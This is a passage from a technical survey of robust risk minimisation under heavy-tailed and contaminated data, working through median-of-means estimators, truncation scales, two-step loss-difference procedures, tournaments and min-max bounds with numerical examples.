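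The bias arises because truncation can lower or raise the two expected losses by different amounts. Let T(z) = z − ρ′(z) be the part that truncation removes. It is constant on [−1, 1], so the values T(u_j(f)) and T(u_j(f*)) can differ only if at least one of the two deviations lies outside that interval. Mathieu and Minsker bound the probability of such a large deviation by 1/M², using Chebyshev's inequality. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the difference in bias, on the scale of the excess risk, by

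D√δ/(M√n) = D√δ/x.

The cancellation occurs in the factor √δ. The bound D√δ/x is smaller than δ when δ exceeds D²/x², which explains the D²/x² term in Theorem 2.2.

With four finite moments, Mathieu and Minsker compare the block averages with normal variables that have the same variances and covariance. Truncation creates no bias for these variables because they are symmetric. The proof replaces the n points of a block with normal ones, one at a time, a technique known as Lindeberg's method. Means and covariances match at every step, so only third-order effects remain. The difference in bias is then at most of order

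β³D√δ/x² + σβ⁴/x³.

The last term contains no δ, so it does not shrink as f approaches f*. It comes from the fourth moment of the loss difference, which the Bernstein condition does not control. Mathieu and Minsker use a crude bound on this moment, twice the largest fourth-moment norm of any loss in the class, and this bound determines the rate N^(-3/4). They note that better estimates would improve the result.

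Since ρ″ changes smoothly, the denominators a(f̂) and a(f*) also differ, by at most order D√δ̂/Δ. This difference multiplies A(f*), which is already small. The product contributes terms of order D²(s + O)/N and a squared bias, neither of which affects the best rates.

### How the excess risk bounds itself

So far δ has been fixed, but δ̂ depends on the sample, so the proof requires inequalities that hold for all relevant δ at once. Mathieu and Minsker divide the range of excess risks into layers, each twice as wide as the one below, and bound the fluctuations in every layer relative to its excess risk. The assumption on the growth of ω(δ) makes these relative fluctuations fall geometrically from layer to layer, so their sum is at most a constant times the largest.

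The remainder requires a similar uniform bound. Squaring a localised version of the slow-rate bound for err(f) produces, among other terms, a small constant times

(√n/Δ)·δ̂².

The inequality would be useless if the term quadratic in δ̂ were larger than δ̂ itself. The slow-rate theorem rules this out because, under its side condition, δ̂ is at most a constant times Δ/√n. One of the two factors of δ̂ therefore cancels √n/Δ, which leaves a small multiple of δ̂. The theorem first shows that f̂ lies in the region where the linear approximation is accurate, and localisation then improves the bound.

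The last step is a contradiction. Suppose that δ̂ exceeds a constant multiple of every term in the theorem. The difference between the denominators then contributes at most δ̂/7, the localised fluctuations and biases at most 2δ̂/7, and the remainders and outliers together at most 3δ̂/7. This gives

δ̂ ≤ 6δ̂/7,

which is impossible for a positive number. The excess risk must therefore be at most of the order of the largest term. The inequalities used along the way fail with probabilities of 2e^(-s), e^(-s) and 7e^(-s), which add up to 10e^(-s).

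Mathieu and Minsker prove the same bounds, up to constants, for an estimate that uses every possible block of n points instead of one fixed split. This estimate doesn't depend on how the learner divides the data. They conjecture that it also has a smaller variance in large samples, but the bounds hold only up to constants, so they can't establish a constant-factor improvement.

### Outliers and the stronger adversary

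Outliers enter the proof only through the blocks they spoil. Since |ρ′| never exceeds 2, a spoiled block can change the sum behind A(f̂) − A(f*) by at most 4, however extreme its points are. With at most O spoiled blocks, the effect on the excess risk is at most of order

(Δ/√n)·4O/k = 4Δ√n·O/N = 4σxε.

The remainder also contains ρ″ and the third derivative of ρ. Both are bounded, so outliers have only a limited effect there too.

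The proof applies concentration inequalities to the blocks that contain no outliers, which requires the points in those blocks to be independent draws from the original distribution. This holds under additive contamination if the learner splits the data without looking at the values. The adversary chooses the outliers after seeing the clean sample, but the split determines which clean points share a block with an outlier, so whether a clean point ends up in an outlier-free block does not depend on its value.

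This step fails if the adversary can replace points, because the adversary can then choose which points to keep based on their values. The theorems as stated therefore do not cover strong contamination. Lugosi and Mendelson, whose adversary can replace points, describe the model in Minsker's earlier paper as "somewhat more restrictive".

However, the approach that de Juan and Mazuelas used for a single median-of-means extends both theorems to strong contamination. One applies the concentration inequalities to all k blocks of the original sample. The attack then alters at most O blocks, and each altered block changes the average of ρ′ by at most 4/k and the average of ρ″ by at most 1/k, simultaneously for every predictor. Outliers enter the proof only through such changes, so only the constants change.

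### Choosing the block size and the truncation scale

Increasing x reduces the bias but gives outliers more influence. With four finite moments, and with σ, β and all constants set to 1, the two costs are

x^(-3) and εx.

The two quantities are equal at x = ε^(-1/4), where both are ε^(3/4). The terms with D² are only of order ε there. If there are no outliers and s is fixed, 1/N replaces ε, so x = N^(1/4) and both quantities are N^(-3/4).

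For 10,000 clean points, this gives x = 10 and a remainder of order 0.001. The learner can use single points with Δ = 10σ, or 100 blocks of 100 points with Δ = σ. Single points are again safer for the side condition. For example, if W = 0.05 and σ = 1, the part that contains W is 0.005 for single points but 0.5 for blocks of 100. In either case, n and Δ do not depend on δ̄ when the data are clean, so the learner can choose them without knowing how complex the class is.

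The value of β matters more than is apparent from the rate. Even with Gaussian regression noise, the squared loss at f* has a kurtosis of 15, so β⁶ is about 58 if f* has the most variable loss in the class. A learner who knows β can reduce its effect by taking x = β^(3/2)ε^(-1/4). The resulting term is σβ^(3/2)ε^(3/4), where β^(3/2) is only about 2.8.

With two finite moments, the bias term D²/x² and the contamination term σεx balance at x = ε^(-1/3), which gives ε^(2/3). On clean data, the corresponding choice is x = N^(1/3) and the rate is N^(-2/3). Mathieu and Minsker state that this rate holds whenever M√n is of order N^(1/3). But Theorem 2.2 also contains the squared bias σ/(M²x), which depends on M separately. At x = N^(1/3), this term is at most of order N^(-2/3) only if

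M is at least of order N^(1/6).

The truncation scale must therefore grow with the sample size, and the blocks can have at most about N^(1/3) points. For N = 10,000, M has to be at least about 4.6 and n at most about 21. If the learner sets M = 1 and reaches x = 21.5 with blocks of 464 points, the squared bias is about 0.046, which is over 20 times N^(-2/3) and larger than N^(-1/2).

The same restriction applies under contamination, where M must be at least of order ε^(-1/6). At ε = 0.01, the best x is about 4.6 and M must be at least about 2.2. If M stays fixed while ε shrinks, the competing terms become σ/x and σεx, and their sum is at least of order √ε. Without outliers, a fixed M also gives the slow rate N^(-1/2). This is because large blocks rely on a normal approximation, and finite variance alone does not guarantee how fast it converges. With four moments the speed is known, so a learner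 can keep Δ near σ and use large blocks.

### What single points gain

Theorem 2.3 covers every block size, which weakens it when each block contains one point. In that case, the argument behind Theorem 2.2 can use higher moments directly. If the losses have p ≥ 2 finite moments, Markov's inequality bounds the probability of a deviation beyond Δ by a multiple of M^(-p), instead of the M^(-2) from Chebyshev's inequality. The difference in bias between f and f* is then at most of order D√δ·M^(-p/2), which is smaller than δ once δ exceeds a multiple of D²/M^p.

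Balancing M^(-p) against the contamination term εM gives M = ε^(-1/(p+1)) and a cost of

ε^(p/(p+1)).

The other bias terms are no larger. On clean data the remainder is of order N^(-p/(p+1)). For p = 2 this agrees with Theorem 2.2, but for p = 4 the exponent is 4/5 instead of 3/4. Mathieu and Minsker do not state this version, although it needs only their representation and a different moment inequality.

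The table compares the powers of ε with those in the uniform bound for the trimmed mean, which gives only slow rates in N.

| Tails of the losses | Uniform bound, trimmed mean | Theorems 2.2 and 2.3 | Direct argument, single points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moments | ε^(1/2) | ε^(2/3) | ε^(2/3) |
| Three moments | ε^(2/3) | ε^(2/3) | ε^(3/4) |
| Four moments | ε^(3/4) | ε^(3/4) | ε^(4/5) |
| Bounded | ε | ε^(3/4) | ε |

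With three or four finite moments, the published fast-rate theorems improve the dependence on N but not on ε, so they give no improvement over the uniform bound when contamination is the main source of error. The direct argument does improve the power of ε, by as much as one additional finite moment would improve it in the uniform bound.

### Linear and logistic regression

For linear predictors v·Z with d coefficients and length at most R, Mathieu and Minsker summarise the four-moment result as

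excess risk ≤ C(d/N + s/N^(3/4) + ε^(3/4)),

with failure probability e^(-s), for s up to a constant multiple of k. The constant C depends on R, the distribution of the data and ρ. The covariates must lie in a bounded set. For squared loss, the true regression function must belong to the class, and the noise must be independent of the covariates and have eight finite moments. For logistic loss, the class does not have to contain the best possible function.

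With N = 10,000, d = 25, ε = 0.01, s = 9.2 and C = 1, the three terms are 0.0025, 0.0092 and 0.0316, which total about 0.043. The slow-rate terms √(d/N), √(s/N) and ε^(3/4) total about 0.11. The gain comes entirely from the terms that depend on N, and contamination now accounts for nearly three quarters of the bound. With a million points and the same fraction of outliers, the total falls only to about 0.032. With 10,000 points and a single outlier, it is about 0.013, and the confidence term is the largest. Since C is unknown, these figures can be used to compare the terms but not to predict the size of the excess risk.

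The squared loss has four moments because the noise has eight. If the noise has only four moments, the loss has two, and Theorem 2.2 applies instead. The bound on δ̄ still holds, because it requires only slightly more than a finite noise variance. With M growing as required, the other terms become s/N^(2/3) and ε^(2/3). In the example, they are about 0.020 and 0.046, and the total rises to about 0.069.

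For logistic regression, assuming bounded covariates rules out heavy-tailed losses. If |v·Z| is at most 3 for every predictor in the class, no clean loss exceeds log(1 + e³) ≈ 3.05. Only outliers can have larger losses, since the covariates chosen by the adversary need not satisfy the bound.

This makes a simpler and stronger argument possible. Let b be the largest possible clean loss, and use single points with Δ = 2b. As long as ε is at most 1/4, truncation does not affect any clean loss. The defining equation then gives

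L̂(f) = (average of the clean losses) + an error of at most 4bε

for every predictor at once. The robust minimiser therefore comes within 8bε of minimising the clean average. The classical fast-rate proof for bounded losses tolerates such a gap, and leads to an excess risk of order d/N + s/N + ε. For logistic regression under these conditions, the powers 3/4 are a product of the general theorem and not a limit on the procedure.

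This shortcut does not work for squared loss with heavy-tailed noise, where Δ must be at least comparable with σ. Much of σ can come from the squared noise η², which all predictors share. The direct minimiser estimates each predictor's expected loss separately, so its truncation scale must be wide enough for the noise, and the influence of outliers therefore grows in proportion to σ.

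## A second step that compares losses and improves the rate

The direct minimiser's truncation scale Δ has to be wide enough for noise that all predictors share, so Mathieu and Minsker add a second step that estimates differences between losses. With four finite moments, this step reduces the contamination term in the excess risk from order ε^(3/4) to order ε.

### Why loss differences allow a smaller truncation scale

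In the one-covariate regression, take a reference predictor v₁ and write u₁ = v₁ − v*. The loss of v minus the loss of v₁ at a data point is

(η − uZ)² − (η − u₁Z)² = −2(u − u₁)Zη + u² − u₁².

The η² terms cancel. With standard normal noise, the loss at v* has a standard deviation of about 1.41. If v₁ has an excess risk of 0.01, so that |u₁| = 0.1, the difference between the losses of v* and v₁ has a standard deviation of 0.2. The truncation scale can then be about seven times smaller, and the maximum influence of outliers falls by the same factor.

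Subtracting the loss of one fixed predictor from every predictor's loss does not change the learning problem, because f* still has the smallest expected value. It does not change ordinary ERM either, but it affects robust ERM because robust estimates are nonlinear.

The effect is visible even without outliers. *Asymptotic normality of robust risk minimizers* (Minsker, 2020) derives the limiting distribution of the estimated coefficients as the sample grows. For linear regression with centred covariates, large blocks, Δ = σ and a smooth ρ very close to Huber's function, the formula gives the direct minimiser about 1.46 times the variance of least squares. About 32% of the blocks have average losses outside the truncation range, mostly because of their noise. Such a block contributes +1 or −1 even if the coefficients change slightly, so it provides no information about them. This raises the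 variance by a factor of about 1/0.683, or 1.46. A min-max estimator based on loss differences has the same limiting variance as least squares. A direct minimiser can match it if Δ grows without limit, but outliers then have more influence.

### The procedure

The second step needs a reference predictor that is already close to f*, and the direct minimiser provides one.

1. Split the sample into two halves without looking at the values.
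2. On the first half, compute the direct minimiser f̂₁, using k₁ blocks and a truncation scale Δ₁ of at least σ.
3. Keep every predictor f with L̂(f) − L̂(f̂₁) ≤ δ′, where δ′ is a known upper bound on the excess risk of f̂₁.
4. On the second half, split the data into k₂ blocks of n₂ points. For each remaining f, compute the robust estimate of L(f) − L(f̂₁), which is the y that minimises

   Σ_j ρ(√n₂(L_j(f) − L_j(f̂₁) − y)/Δ₂).

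   Choose the predictor f̂₂ with the smallest estimate.

The scale in the last step is Δ₂ = M₂D√(7δ′), where M₂ is at least 1 and D comes from the Bernstein condition. This scale is too small for the whole class, because the losses of a distant predictor can differ from those of f̂₁ by far more than Δ₂. The third step removes these predictors.

That step must also keep f*. The bounds behind Theorem 2.3 show that, with high probability, L̂(f*) − L̂(f̂₁) is at most 6δ′/7, so f* remains. Now suppose that another remaining predictor f has excess risk a. Since f̂₁ minimises L̂, the estimated loss of f exceeds that of f* by at most δ′. The error in this comparison is at most 6/7 of the larger of δ′ and a. Therefore

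a ≤ δ′ + (6/7)·max(δ′, a),

which implies a ≤ 7δ′.

The Bernstein condition then bounds the standard deviation of the loss difference between f and f* by D√(7δ′), and of that between f̂₁ and f* by D√δ′. The loss difference between f and f̂₁ therefore has a standard deviation of at most the sum of these bounds, about 3.6D√δ′. Taking M₂ = 1.4 makes Δ₂ at least this large.

### Theorem 2.4

Write x₂ = M₂√n₂, and let β again be the largest fourth-moment norm of the losses divided by σ. Theorem 2.4 of Mathieu and Minsker bounds the excess risk of f̂₂ by

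δ̄ + C(D² + D√δ′·x₂)·(β⁶/x₂⁴ + (s + O)/N),

with failure probability 20e^(-s) and C depending only on ρ. This is the bound for the direct minimiser with D√δ′ in place of σ. The critical radius δ̄ does not change, because the loss of f̂₁ cancels whenever the second step compares f with f*.

The theorem assumes four finite moments and the Bernstein condition. In both steps, the bias measure G and the ratio (s + O)/k must be small. The proof also needs enough blocks, or a large enough truncation scale, to satisfy

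k₁M₁² ≥ C′NW²/σ² and k₂M₂² ≥ C′Nδ′/D²,

where M₁ = Δ₁/σ and C′ is a large constant. The second inequality keeps the random errors among the remaining predictors well within the smaller truncation range.

### How ε^(3/4) becomes ε

Mathieu and Minsker simplify the bound by taking both k₁ and k₂ of order N√ε, with Δ₁ near σ and Δ₂ near √δ′. Each block then has about ε^(-1/2) points, so x = M√n is of order ε^(-1/4) in both steps. The table shows the arithmetic with σ, D, β and all constants set to 1, and with δ̄ and s/N small enough to ignore.

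| Quantity | Power of ε | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| x in both steps | ε^(-1/4) | 3.2 |
| Effect of outliers in the first step, σxε | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 |
| Spread of the loss differences, √δ′ | ε^(3/8) | 0.18 |
| Effect of outliers in the second step, √δ′·xε | ε^(9/8) | 0.0056 |
| Bias and outlier terms multiplied by D² | ε | 0.01 |

The term that used to dominate is now smaller than the terms multiplied by D². The factor √δ′·x₂ is at most of constant order, so the whole bound reduces to

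excess risk ≤ δ̄ + C(ε + s/N),

where C now depends on D as well as ρ. A third step of the same kind would not improve the order, because the terms multiplied by D² do not depend on δ′.

With 25 coefficients, 10,000 points, ε = 0.01, s = 9.2 and C = 1, this simplified bound is about 0.013, compared with 0.043 for the direct minimiser. These figures overstate the improvement, because both simplified bounds leave out terms that still matter at this level of contamination. With every term of the two theorems included and all constants set to 1, the bound falls from 0.090 to 0.043. It falls by a larger factor when ε is smaller. With a million points and ε = 0.0001, the full bound falls from 0.0023 to 0.00034.

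Constants can delay the gain further. In the one-covariate regression with standard normal noise, D = 2, so the bound on the standard deviation of the loss differences is about 7.3√δ′. This bound is below 1.41, the standard deviation of the loss itself, only when δ′ is below about 0.04.

The number of blocks, k, can be smaller than N√ε, down to about Nε^(2/3), provided that it is also well above Nδ̄. At ε = 0.01, blocks can therefore have between about 10 and 22 points. Using single points instead of blocks, with M₂ = ε^(-1/4), gives the same bound and satisfies the condition on k₂M₂² more easily.

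On clean data, x₂ of order N^(1/4) makes the bias term 1/N. If δ̄ is at most of order N^(-1/2), the excess risk is then of order δ̄ + (1 + s)/N, so the remainder of order N^(-3/4) disappears.

Li and Neykov proved that, for squared loss, a contamination term of order ε cannot be improved if the noise is only known to have finite variance. Theorem 2.4, however, assumes lighter tails.

### What the learner must know

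The bound δ′ contains σ, β, D, δ̄ and the unknown constant C. Mathieu and Minsker call the requirement restrictive, but note that earlier methods have similar requirements. If δ′ is too small, the third step may discard f*, and the guarantee no longer holds. If it is too large, more distant predictors remain and Δ₂ has to be wider.

The learner has some room for error between these extremes. Any valid δ′ up to order √ε keeps √δ′·x₂ at constant order, so a learner could set δ′ to a multiple of √ε. When δ̄ and s/N are small, this value exceeds the excess risk of f̂₁ once ε is small enough, whatever the value of C. At ε = 0.01, though, √ε is only about three times ε^(3/4), so a large C would still make this choice invalid. Choosing the settings without knowing δ′ is a separate problem.

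The confidence parameter also has a limit. The excess risk of f̂₁ includes a term of order x₁s/N, where x₁ = M₁√n₁, and δ′ must cover it. Keeping δ′ below order √ε therefore requires s to be at most of order

Nε^(3/4).

With a single outlier, ε = 1/N and the limit is N^(1/4), which matches the range s ≤ cN^(1/4) in the corollary for squared loss. For 10,000 points, N^(1/4) is 10. A failure probability of 0.0001 requires s ≈ 12.2 because of the factor 20, so the corollary may not cover even this ordinary confidence level, depending on c. With 100 outliers, the limit rises to about 316.

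### The cost of splitting the sample

Each step uses half of the data. In the example with 25 coefficients, this doubles d/N from 0.0025 to 0.005. A random split puts about half of the outliers in each part, but the theorem also covers the case where they all fall in the same part, whose contamination fraction would then be 2ε. These changes affect the constants but not the rate.

The split also has a weakness that the published proof does not address. Mathieu and Minsker treat f̂₁ as fixed when they analyse the second half, relying on the two halves being disjoint. This is correct for clean data, where disjoint halves are independent. Under additive contamination, however, the adversary sees all the clean points before choosing the outliers, so the outliers in the first half, and therefore f̂₁, can depend on clean points in the second half.

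For linear predictors, the learner can fix this by rounding f̂₁ to the nearest point of a finite grid chosen before seeing the data. The theorem must then hold for every grid point at once, which replaces s with s + log K for a grid of K points. The grid can be coarse because f̂₁ only has to be within order √δ′ of f*. For example, with 25 uncorrelated covariates of variance 1, coefficient vectors of length at most 1 and δ′ = 0.09, a grid with log K of about 51 is enough. With constants set to 1, the log K term adds about 0.005 to the bound.

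### Which moments matter

For squared loss, only the first step needs the noise η to have eight finite moments, because it estimates whole losses, which contain η². A loss difference contains η only to the first power, so four noise moments are enough for the second step if the predictors are bounded. A different first step could therefore allow a weaker moment assumption.

Mathieu and Minsker also define β in the theorem using whole losses, but their proof applies Theorem 2.3 to loss differences. The relevant ratio is therefore the fourth-moment norm of those differences divided by a multiple of √δ′. For linear regression, this ratio stays bounded if the noise has four moments and the kurtosis of every linear combination of the covariates is bounded, because the second- and fourth-moment norms of the differences then shrink at the same rate.

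In other classes the ratio can grow as δ′ shrinks. Suppose two predictors differ by a fixed amount on a region of probability p and agree elsewhere. The standard deviation of their loss difference is of order √p and its fourth-moment norm is of order p^(1/4), so the ratio is of order p^(-1/4), or about 10 when p = 0.0001. The bound contains the sixth power of this ratio, so the simplified rate may not follow from it.

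Theorem 2.2 offers a way around this, because it uses only variances. Applied to the loss differences with single points, it gives a bias of order D²/x₂² and an outlier term of order D√δ′·x₂ε. If δ′ is of order ε^(3/4), the two balance at order

ε^(11/12).

At ε = 0.01 this is about 0.015, compared with 0.01 for the linear term and 0.032 for the direct minimiser.

Mathieu and Minsker state that their reasoning extends to losses with only two finite moments, but they do not give the rate. The same calculation gives δ′ of order ε^(2/3) after the first step and ε^(8/9) after the second. Unlike in the four-moment theorem, further steps on fresh data would improve the rate. A third step would give ε^(26/27), and the exponent would approach 1 with more steps.

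### Classification and regression over larger classes

Mathieu and Minsker apply the simplified bound to classes that need not be linear. They measure the size of a class by its covering numbers. A covering number is the smallest number of balls of radius r that together contain the class, with distance measured in root mean square. Let H(z) be the largest absolute prediction that any f in F makes at z. The assumption is that, for every distribution of the covariates, the covering number is at most

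(A‖H‖/r)^V,

where ‖H‖ is the root-mean-square size of H. The exponent V acts as a dimension. For VC-subgraph classes, it is the VC dimension, a standard combinatorial measure of how flexible a class is. The function H must also have sub-Gaussian tails. Let B be the smallest number for which E exp(H(Z)²/B²) ≤ 2.

For classification with a convex loss of bounded slope, such as the logistic or hinge loss, the result is

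excess risk ≤ C(ε + (V·B·log^(3/2)(e²A²N) + s)/N),

with failure probability 20e^(-s). The class does not have to contain the best possible function, but the Bernstein condition must hold. For logistic loss this does not always require bounded predictions. With standard Gaussian covariates and linear predictors of length at most R, it holds with D of order R^(3/2), which avoids the exponential dependence on the range of predictions. Similar bounds hold for regression with Huber's loss or quantile loss. The assumption on H excludes covariates with heavy tails, whereas Chinot and colleagues need only moment assumptions on the covariates for their min-max median-of-means method.

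For squared loss, the class must be convex and contain the true regression function, and the noise must be independent of the covariates. Define

‖η‖₂,₁ = ∫₀^∞ √P(|η| > t) dt,

which is finite whenever the noise has slightly more than two moments. The bound is then

excess risk ≤ C(ε + (V·log²(A²N)·(B² + ‖η‖₂,₁²) + s)/N),

for s up to order N^(1/4). Mathieu and Minsker add that the factor log²(A²N) can be dropped if the predictors are uniformly bounded.

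The proof for squared loss splits the loss difference into h² − 2ηh, where h = f − f* and η is the noise. The largest value of H² among N data points grows like log N, which contributes to the logarithms. For the term containing ηh, Mathieu and Minsker use a multiplier inequality, which bounds the fluctuations of ηh by ‖η‖₂,₁ times those of h. Heavy-tailed noise therefore affects δ̄ only through ‖η‖₂,₁.

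The logarithms make the class-size term large at moderate sample sizes. With V = 25, N = 10,000 and A = B = 1, this term is about 0.094 for classification, before any constant. The direct calculation for linear predictors gave 0.0025, and even the slow-rate term √(V/N) is 0.05.

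## Procedures that compare predictors in pairs

The two-step estimator compares every predictor with one reference predictor, which must already be close to f*. Other procedures compare each predictor with all its rivals, so they don't need a good starting point. They estimate only loss differences, which for squared loss greatly weakens the moment conditions on the noise.

### Splitting the squared-loss difference

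Suppose that F is convex, and let h = f − f*. Let η = Y − f*(Z) be the residual of the best predictor in F, which may depend on Z. The loss difference again splits into two parts:

ℓ_f − ℓ_f* = h(Z)² − 2ηh(Z).

Mendelson's analysis of plain ERM treats these two parts separately. The quadratic part h(Z)² is never negative, so it always favours f*. A rare huge value of h(Z) only makes this part larger, so a proof needs only a lower bound on it. The multiplier part 2ηh(Z) can have either sign and can by chance make f look better than f*, so a proof needs an upper bound on its estimated mean. Its true mean causes no difficulty, because E ηh(Z) ≤ 0 when F is convex.

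The distance r from f to f* is the root-mean-square size of h(Z), so the quadratic part has mean r². If the noise is independent of Z and has variance σ_η², the multiplier part has standard deviation 2σ_ηr, and its average over N points deviates from its mean by about 2σ_ηr/√N. Because r² shrinks faster than r, this deviation dominates near f*, and the quadratic part dominates once r exceeds 2σ_η/√N. For N = 10,000 and σ_η = 1, this threshold is a distance of 0.02, which corresponds to an excess risk of 0.0004.

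### The small-ball condition

The lower bound on the quadratic part can fail if h(Z) is usually zero and occasionally large, because most samples then contain few points that distinguish f from f*. The small-ball condition excludes this. It requires constants c₀ and α₀ such that, for every f in F,

P(|h(Z)| ≥ c₀r) ≥ α₀.

Lecué and Lerasle (2017) show in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* that the small-ball condition is equivalent to a comparison of two moments, r ≤ θ₀·E|h(Z)|. The condition implies the comparison with θ₀ = 1/(c₀α₀). Conversely, the comparison implies the condition for any c₀ below 1/θ₀, with α₀ = (1/θ₀ − c₀)².

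For linear predictors and Gaussian covariates, θ₀ is √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. For a single covariate with Student's t distribution and three degrees of freedom, it is π/2 ≈ 1.57. That distribution has an infinite fourth moment, so the Bernstein condition fails under squared loss, but the small-ball condition easily holds. If a covariate is zero 99% of the time and Gaussian otherwise, θ₀ rises to about 12.5. Chinot and colleagues point out that histograms are also a problem. If a predictor differs from f* on only one of m equally likely cells, θ₀ is √m, which grows without bound as the cells become finer.

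The condition gives a lower bound on the average of h(Z)² over a block of n points. The average of |h(Z)| over the block has expectation at least r/θ₀ and standard deviation at most r/√n. If n = 16θ₀², Chebyshev's inequality implies that this average exceeds r/(2θ₀) with probability at least 3/4. The average of h(Z)² is at least the square of the average of |h(Z)|, so it is then at least r²/(4θ₀²). For Gaussian covariates, about 25 points per block are enough. The argument relies only on the variance of h(Z), whereas using Chebyshev's inequality to bound the average of h(Z)² from both sides would require a fourth moment.

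### The median-of-means tournament

Lugosi and Mendelson (2016), in *Risk minimization by median-of-means tournaments*, turned this into a procedure for clean, heavy-tailed data. The learner first fixes a target distance r and splits the sample into three equal parts.

1. On the first part, estimate the distance between every two predictors f and g by applying median-of-means to the values |f(Z_i) − g(Z_i)|. If the estimate is below a fixed multiple of r, the two predictors do not play each other.
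2. Split the second part into k blocks. In each remaining match, the predictor with the smaller average loss on a block wins that block, and a predictor that wins more than half of the blocks wins the match. Keep every predictor that has not lost a match.
3. On the third part, test each remaining f against each remaining g with the block averages of 2(g(Z) − f(Z))(f(Z) − Y). The predictor f passes if more than half of the averages are above a small negative threshold of order −r². Choose any predictor that passes all its tests.

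In the second step, a block of n points favours f* over a predictor at distance r if the multiplier noise, of order σ_ηr/√n, is well below r². This requires n of order σ_η²/r², so k can be of order Nr²/σ_η². Each block then favours f* with probability well above one half, and the probability that most blocks are wrong is exponentially small in k. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that, except with that small probability, f* wins all the matches it plays. Any other unbeaten predictor cannot have played f*, since it would have lost, so it lies within a constant multiple of r of f*. The first step is necessary because f* could lose to a very close predictor by chance.

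A predictor close to f* can still have an excess risk much larger than r². Suppose that Y = 2Z, where Z equals ±1 with equal probability, and that F contains v·Z only for v between −1 and 1. Then f* has v = 1. The predictor with v = 0.95 is 0.05 from f*, but its excess risk is 1.05² − 1 = 0.1025, about 40 times the squared distance. The third step detects this by averaging a quantity whose expectation is the slope of the expected loss at f in the direction of g. At f*, this slope is nonnegative in every direction. At v = 0.95, it is −0.105 in the direction of f*, so that predictor fails the test when r is small enough.

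The main theorem assumes that F is convex and that the fourth-moment norms of f − g and Y − f are at most L times their root-mean-square sizes, for all f and g in F. If r is at least twice a critical radius, the chosen predictor has an excess risk of order r², with failure probability

exp(−c·N·min(1, r²/σ_η²)),

where σ_η is now a known upper bound on the root-mean-square size of η. If the noise is independent of Z and f* is the true regression function, the third step is unnecessary. The noise then needs only a finite variance, and the predictors need slightly more than two moments.

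For linear regression with d coefficients, the critical radius is of order σ_η√(d/N). Setting the exponent equal to s gives

excess risk ≤ C·σ_η²(d + s)/N,

for s up to a constant multiple of N. With 25 coefficients, 10,000 points and s = 9.2, the right-hand side is 0.0034 when C and σ_η are 1. At an excess risk of order σ_η²d/N, the tournament's failure probability is exponentially small in d. Lugosi and Mendelson show that least squares can guarantee only a constant failure probability at that level under the same assumptions.

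The learner must know L, σ_η and a suitable r, and the tournament compares infinitely many pairs even for linear predictors. The theorem also assumes clean data. A majority vote gives some protection against outliers, since O outliers corrupt at most O blocks, but only if f* wins by more than O blocks.

### Min-max median-of-means

Lecué and Lerasle replaced the tournament with a single optimisation problem. The best predictor f* minimises, over f, the largest value of L(f) − L(g) that any rival g can produce. Their estimator replaces this difference with its median-of-means estimate, written MOM:

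f̂ minimises max over g in F of MOM(ℓ_f − ℓ_g).

With one block, this is ordinary ERM. With more blocks it differs from minimising the median-of-means of ℓ_f, because medians are not linear.

The proof first considers predictors at distance r from f*. For each such predictor, two conditions each hold on at least three quarters of the blocks: the average of h(Z)² is at least r²/(16θ₀²), and the multiplier part exceeds its mean by at most a small fraction of r². Both conditions therefore hold on at least half of the blocks, and on those blocks f* has a smaller average loss than the predictor. These counts allow for the spoiled blocks if k is at least 8O.

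Because F is convex, the result extends to predictors farther from f*. If f is at distance qr from f* with q > 1, the predictor f* + (f − f*)/q belongs to F and lies at distance r. Moving from there to f multiplies the quadratic part by q² and the multiplier part only by q, so the advantage of f* grows by a factor of at least q.

The estimator f̂ must then be close to f*. Let γ be a level of order r² such that, in the median, no predictor within distance r of f* beats f* by more than γ, and f* beats every predictor beyond distance r by more than γ. The worst comparison for f* is then at most γ. Since f̂ has the smallest worst comparison, its own is also at most γ. In particular, f* beats f̂ by at most γ, so f̂ lies within distance r of f*.

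Oliveira and Resende summarise the resulting bound, up to constants, as

distance from f̂ to f* ≤ θ₀²·(critical radius + κ₂√(ε + s/N)),

where κ₂ is the largest standard deviation of ηh(Z) divided by r. For independent noise, κ₂ = σ_η. Squaring this gives a contamination term of order ε in the excess risk, with only two finite moments for the noise.

For linear regression, the excess risk is of order σ_η²(d + s + O)/N, so about d outliers leave the order unchanged. Lecué and Lerasle define an estimator's breakdown number as the number of added points it can withstand while keeping a given rate. They also analyse a penalised version for sparse problems, which withstands about 31 outliers, up to a constant, when 5 of 1,000 coefficients are nonzero.

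Their outliers are arbitrary, but the remaining points must be independent, as they are under additive contamination. These points may have different distributions if their first two moments agree closely enough. The learner must choose k to be at least 8O and also above a level that depends on the critical radius, and the theorem allows

O ≤ N/(768θ₀²).

For Gaussian covariates this is 8 outliers in a sample of 10,000. The confidence level is more restrictive: with k blocks the failure probability is 4exp(−7k/9216), so reaching 0.0001 takes about 14,000 blocks. The theorem also requires at least 96θ₀² points per block, so the sample must have at least about 2.1 million points.

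### Losses with bounded slope

Chinot and colleagues apply the same estimator to convex losses whose slope in the prediction is at most a constant Λ, such as the logistic, hinge, Huber and absolute losses. The split into two parts is no longer necessary, because

|ℓ_f − ℓ_f*| ≤ Λ|h(Z)|.

The spread of the loss difference therefore depends only on the predictors, and the noise need not have finite moments. The analysis also replaces the small-ball condition with its own local version of the Bernstein condition, which requires r² to be at most A times the excess risk for predictors at one particular distance r from f*.

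On a block of n points, the average loss difference has an expectation of at least r²/A and a standard deviation of at most Λr/√n. By Chebyshev's inequality, f* wins the block with probability at least 3/4 once r² is at least 4A²Λ²k/N. Dividing by A gives an excess risk of order

AΛ²k/N,

to which the size of the class adds its usual term. Since k must be a constant multiple of O, contamination again costs order ε. Convexity of the loss takes care of distant predictors. If f is q times as far from f* as a predictor on the same line, its loss exceeds that of f* by at least q times as much at every data point.

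This result covers the histograms that the small-ball condition excludes. Chinot and colleagues also drop the Bernstein condition. Without it, the excess risk generally has a slow rate, and the theorem no longer bounds the distance from f̂ to f*.

### Trimmed means and the exponent 2 − 2/p

Oliveira and Resende use the same min-max form for squared loss but estimate each difference with a trimmed mean. They allow strong contamination, and at each end they drop

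⌊εN⌋ + max(⌈s + log 3⌉, ⌈εN/2⌉)

of the N loss differences. The set of dropped points can change with every pair of predictors.

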